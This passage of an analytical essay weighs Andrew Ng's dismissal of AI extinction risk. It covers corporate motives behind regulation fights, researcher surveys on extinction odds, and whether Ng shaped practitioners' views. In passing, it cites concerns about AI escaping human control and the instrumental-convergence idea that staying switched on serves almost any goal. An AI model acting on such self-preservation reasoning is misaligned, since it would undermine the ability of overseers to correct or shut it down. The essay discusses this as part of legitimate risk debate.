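Ng repeated his accusation on Bloomberg TV in September, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off more warnings. He thought the warnings were a publicity campaign, but Constantin wrote that The Next Web had found people imitating one another, with no sign of coordination.

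Companies can support rules that hurt their rivals and oppose rules that hurt themselves, so Ng and Hinton may both be right. Checking this requires looking at particular rules, and SB 1047 fits Ng's theory badly. The bill would have applied mainly to the companies with the most money, and Google and OpenAI opposed it, as did Meta, which published open models. After legislators accepted some of its amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

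The 2026 dispute over open-weight models fits better. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that American labs were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open models threatened their business. In July, when the US government was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organized an industry letter against them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first, according to Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt. OpenAI and Google signed within days, after their absence had made the news. Anthropic said it opposed a ban, but Masnick thought the restrictions it wanted would remove everything that makes open models good. By the time Ng spoke in August, two of the three leading labs had publicly sided with open models, though perhaps reluctantly.

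Fear of extinction doesn't always lead people to oppose open models either. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), danielms, who expects AI to escape human control, calls for a halt to frontier development, which would affect Anthropic and OpenAI most. He sees no need to ban open-weight models, because they are well behind the labs' internal systems. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open models.

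### What motives can show

A commercial motive is a reason to trust a warning less, but it doesn't show that the danger is unreal. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the risk existed, because the warning is profitable either way, then its warning is not evidence. People should believe whatever they would have believed without it, which could still be that the risk is high.

The same test applies to Ng, whose businesses benefit from cheap, lightly regulated models. If he would play down the risk whether or not it was real, his opinion is weak evidence, and his arguments have to be judged on their merits. Hinton's warning does better on this test because he gave up a job to make it. Ng could answer that Hinton gained attention, but a list of motives that includes attention would cover almost anyone who speaks in public, including Ng.

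Ng accepts most of this. In the 2024 letter he declared his own bias as "strongly pro open source". He also wrote that people's motivations "are hard to guess", that he tries to argue about the effects of policies, and that substantive arguments should carry the most weight. This is the right standard, but he departed from it in both of his 2026 appearances.

### Is Ng an accelerationist?

An accelerationist holds that people should develop AI as fast as possible, with little or no restraint. Opponents often use the word loosely for anyone who fights AI regulation. Some people do embrace the idea, including Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the "effective accelerationism" movement. He signed the same letter against SB 1047 as LeCun.

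In his June 2023 letter, *Existential Risk?*, Ng recommended an essay in which Andreessen argued that every new technology sets off a moral panic. Ng found the argument sound but said he was more worried than Andreessen about lost jobs. He also noted that the current fears, unlike earlier ones, had support from prominent scientists. Ng has since become less worried about jobs. At the 2026 panel, he said that talk of AI's effect on them "gets blown out of proportion".

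Ng and Andreessen differ more on regulation. Andreessen has suggested that slowing AI down is akin to murder, according to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* in Tech Policy Press. Ng told senators that he wanted rules for medical devices, lending software and self-driving cars, with stricter requirements for products that reach more people. He also asked Congress to make large platforms give regulators, academics and journalists the information they need to spot problems, and to extend a proposed transparency law for social media to AI companies with large audiences.

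Ng's support for transparency doesn't necessarily extend to the state bills that followed SB 1047. Legislators in California, New York and Michigan proposed that major developers publish their safety protocols, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). These bills apply to companies that build powerful models, while Ng wanted to regulate products with many users. Andreessen Horowitz fought New York's bill even though it was mainly about transparency, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. After Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, Ng conceded in *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation* that ten years may have been too long. He suggested a ban of about two years on only the most problematic proposals.

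"Accelerationist" is therefore an inaccurate description of Ng's general position. But he opposed the pause, licensing, rules based on a model's size, and SB 1047, all of which would have restrained the development of powerful models. Safety researchers care most about that restraint, and his practical position on it is close to Andreessen's.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses extinction risk more completely than Ng does. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he calls talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and says some companies hope for regulations that favor them. Ng makes the same accusation, but he published an estimate above zero and asked the government to check such estimates. Huang also has a more direct interest, since Nvidia sells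 chips to companies on both sides of the argument about open models.

Other critics dismiss extinction scenarios because they want more attention on the harm AI is doing now. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter he wrote after the discussion with LeCun, Ng praised the linguist Emily Bender for showing line by line how the pause proposal fed hype about AI. Bender also criticizes the technology itself and the companies that sell it. Ng shared her objection to the hype but wanted to protect the pace of progress, and in the same letter he called ChatGPT's success "wildly exciting".

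The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejects the idea that AI will kill everyone by 2030. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that constant talk of the end of the world has made it harder to deal with AI's real risks. Ng says much the same, but Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

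## How much practitioner skepticism can be traced to Ng

An engineer who doubts that AI could kill everyone may have got that view from Ng, LeCun, Huang, a colleague, or years of working with software that breaks. Attributing much of practitioners' skepticism to Ng would require evidence that many of them have heard his view, that many share it, and that many of those who share it would think differently if they had never heard it from him. The size of his audience is evidence only for the first of these.

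### A test for influence

A single survey question could measure how many practitioners have heard Ng's view, and Kaggle could have added one when it asked them where they studied. Surveys can also measure how many share his view, although the results depend heavily on the wording. Showing that he changed their minds requires an experiment or something close to one.

DeepLearning.AI is well placed to test Ng's influence with an experiment. The company could ask new learners in *Generative AI for Everyone* how likely they think extinction is, show a random half of them the video in which Ng discusses it, and ask everyone again a few months later. Suppose the share who think the risk is negligible rises from 50% to 60% among those who saw the video, and from 50% to 54% among those who didn't. The video's effect is then 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. Without the comparison group, the whole 10-point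 rise would be attributed to the video, including the 4 points that came from the news or from learning more about AI. If anyone has run such a study on Ng's learners, it is not well known.

A teacher may have a large audience that agrees with him and still have changed few minds. Suppose 40% of practitioners have heard Ng discuss AI extinction risk, half of them were already skeptics, and he persuaded one in ten of the rest. He has then changed the minds of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 2%, of practitioners. Yet 55% of those who heard him now share his view, and an observer could easily mistake them all for converts. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

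Two studies of material other than Ng's give some idea of how much influence to expect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk of about an hour by Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

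Beginners may therefore be easier to persuade, and Ng teaches many of them. But the study had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and they answered the second set of questions right after hearing Soares's argument.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did use a comparison group. Field gave AI experts one of four readings at random. Three were warnings about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not discuss extinction. None of the readings changed opinions much. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Still, a few minutes of reading doesn't seem to change the opinions of people who already work in AI very much, and Ng's passages on extinction are about as short as these readings. Reading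 his newsletter every week for years might have a larger effect.

### What AI researchers believe

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those invited, 2,778 people, took part in the October 2023 survey. The researchers randomly split the participants among three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

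| Respondents estimated the chance that... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Ng put the risk over the next 100 years at 1 in 10 million. The median researcher's estimate was 5%, or 500,000 times higher, although the question also covered disempowerment and Ng estimated only one scenario. The survey answers shouldn't be taken too literally, because respondents gave a higher median probability to AI causing this outcome through loss of control than to AI causing it in any way, which includes loss of control. The answers are also three years old. The forecasts for 2027 and 2047 that PYMNTS attributed to an October 2025 study come from the same survey, whose results weren't published in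 a journal until 2025.

The researchers were closer to Ng on some other points. About 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Their view of alignment was a milder version of Ng's remark about Mars, since most called it an important problem but they generally didn't think working on it now was more valuable than working on other AI problems.

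Some researchers object to the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer it. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted answering because the questions never specified how extinction would happen, and Ng makes the same complaint. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had taken money from groups that campaign on existential risk.

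Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the subject also had a median estimate of 5%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the sample was mostly people already alarmed about AI.

The wording of the question is a more serious problem. Grace and her colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the wording. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. That gap is about as wide as the one between Ng and the median researcher. Grace doubts that the effect would carry over to AI researchers, partly because those who have thought most about the subject give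 similar or higher figures. But the survey is better evidence that researchers don't rule out extinction than of the odds they would defend.

In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 3,718 written answers by topic. About 3% named existential risk and another 4% alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the result a corrective to media hype.

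The survey shows that few researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it is much weaker evidence that they dismiss the possibility. Someone who puts the risk at 5% may still worry more about the fake videos already in circulation. Only 1.4% of respondents said that nothing worried them.

Grace has in turn criticized this survey for a response rate of 4%. The London team gives 7.6%, which includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace's figure includes only the 4,260 people whose answers the team used, out of 99,516 invited.

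Field's sample was far smaller, at 111 people, but some of the statements they rated are closer to Ng's own words. Before the readings, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 43% that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Yet 77% said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some of them must also have agreed that AGI was too far away to worry about.

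A large minority of researchers therefore seem to share Ng's doubts, but few of these results suggest that his near-certainty is typical. The surveys mostly covered people who publish papers. Working engineers and students make up much more of Ng's audience, and they could be either more or less skeptical.

Opinion may since have moved away from Ng's view. In a 2023 survey by Grace and her colleagues, 35% of researchers said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The comparison is rough because the 2023 survey didn't offer stopping as an answer.

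The earlier trend also shows little sign of Ng's influence. The median chance that researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, while his audience grew by millions. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, but the mean answer to the direct question about extinction rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. A flat median doesn't rule out influence, because systems like ChatGPT may have raised people's estimates while Ng was lowering them.

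### Other reasons for doubt

In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 essay for New Scientist, David Krueger, who later proposed the one-sentence format of the Statement on AI Risk, asked why so many AI researchers dismiss the danger. He gives mainly cultural and historical reasons. By 2012, he writes, several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and worked on narrower tasks instead. When people outside the field raised the question again, researchers were, in his view, too quick to treat them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction.

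On this account, the culture shaped Ng as much as he shaped it, since he had been on Stanford's faculty for a decade by 2012. In 2015, a commenter on *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* named LeCun, Ng and Bengio as the most outspoken people who thought AI risk was overhyped. Bengio later changed his mind, but a student in 2015 could have picked up the same doubts from any of the three.

The argument that AGI is too distant was common among researchers. Field took the survey's statements from 42 interviews with AI experts, which the researcher Vael Gates began in 2022, and this argument was one of the nine main objections. The fact that interviewees raised it doesn't show who, if anyone, had persuaded them of it.

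Among the London team's respondents, 10% of those who did not think AGI was inevitable named hype as their main worry, against 2% of those who did. Someone who has watched companies oversell AI for years could suspect that talk of superintelligence is also hype without hearing it from Ng.

Professional interest could also produce these opinions. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Field's industry respondents were also somewhat more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, though there were fewer than 20 of them. Safety researchers, whose careers depend on the risk being worth studying, disagreed strongly. But people may choose a career because of what they already believe, so these differences don't show that people's jobs shaped their opinions.

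Students choose their teachers in the same way. Suppose 100 people are considering a course on building AI, and 30 of them fear that AI could cause extinction. If half of those 30 stay away, 70 of the remaining 85 students, or 82%, are skeptics before the course begins. If Ng is right that extinction warnings put young people off AI, some of the skepticism among practitioners exists because worried people never entered the field.

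Field thinks a better explanation is that many skeptics don't know the arguments. In the survey, 63% of experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to Bengio's point that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. The causation may also run the other way, since people who find the subject silly have little reason to read about it.

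Ng could have contributed to this ignorance by teaching machine learning without the alignment problem. That would be a kind of influence, but measuring it would require knowing what his students would have learned elsewhere, and an ordinary university course might have left the subject out too. His students can also easily find opposing views. In *A dilemma for AI*, a thread on DeepLearning.AI's forum, one reply recommends books by Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who both warn about advanced AI, along with Ng's newsletter and his discussion with LeCun.

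### Colleagues who came to the opposite view

Some of Ng's former colleagues were not persuaded, including Altman and Amodei, who both signed the Statement on AI Risk. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow, who invented an influential method for generating images, also studied or worked with Ng.

These cases refute only the very strong claim that learning from Ng makes people skeptics. They involve a handful of famous people out of millions of learners, and the leaders of AI companies had many later reasons to form their own views. Altman was at Stanford about ten years before Ng made the Mars comparison, so he can hardly have picked it up there. If Ng has an effect, it is more likely to be on people with no other source of information about extinction risk, and everyone in this group had other sources.

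### What safety researchers say about his influence

Safety researchers have often discussed Ng's arguments but have written very little about how many people he has persuaded. Russell's reply to the Mars comparison, for example, addresses whether the comparison is sound. Krueger and Field both try to explain researchers' skepticism, and they point to the field's culture or to unfamiliarity with the arguments for AI risk.

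One of the few direct judgments comes from an anonymous commenter in the 2015 thread, who wrote that Ng's remarks wouldn't take the discussion anywhere interesting but could push the subject "back very slightly" toward being something only weird people worry about. The commenter was guessing about the general public, but this kind of influence is plausible. A respected engineer can make a worry embarrassing without refuting it, and someone who drops the subject out of embarrassment might never think to credit him.

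When Ng asked in 2023 for people who could explain the danger to him, some of those who worry about extinction thought his standing made it important to find the right person. This shows they considered him worth persuading, though they may have hoped to reach his followers through him or only to change his own mind.

### Students who are afraid of AI

Ng has himself written about how extinction warnings influence students. In his Halloween letter in The Batch, he wrote that high school students taking courses from Kira Learning, a company in AI Fund's portfolio, had said they were apprehensive about AI because they'd heard it might lead to human extinction, and they didn't want to be part of that. He asked whether such warnings were scaring students away from careers that would be good for them and for society.

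The reports are evidence that some students have heard the warnings and dislike them. Ng didn't say how many students, or whether any of them gave up on AI, and these students were still taking the course. To show that the warnings deter people, he would need to compare the later choices of students who had heard them with those of similar students who hadn't. Critics who blame him for practitioners' skepticism would need the same kind of comparison.

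Students also have other reasons to be uneasy. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 28 computer science students rated how stressed AI made them about their career prospects. On a seven-point scale, 12 chose the midpoint of four and 11 chose a higher number. Extinction warnings could even draw some students into the field to work on safety.

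Harvard undergraduates don't seem especially frightened by the risk of extinction from AI. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 poll of 273 of them, in which about 40% agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. A year earlier, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement.

### The resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, because he feared where AI was going. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. But he had worked inside the companies he was criticizing, so his case tells us little about teenagers who have only heard the warnings.

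Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also backed Coxon and saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Both work on safety, so their support doesn't show what ordinary engineers think.

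Many tech workers made fun of Coxon's post. It reached 150 million views, and within days people were copying its format and replacing the line about extinction with something absurd, Constantin wrote. Some of them presumably thought the warning was ridiculous, but others may have been nervous or just joining in. People who took the post seriously also had less reason to write a parody. Nobody has counted the jokes or asked the people who made them what they believe. Bloomberg published Ng's interview on September 17, more than a week after the resignation, so the interview can't have prompted the first jokes.
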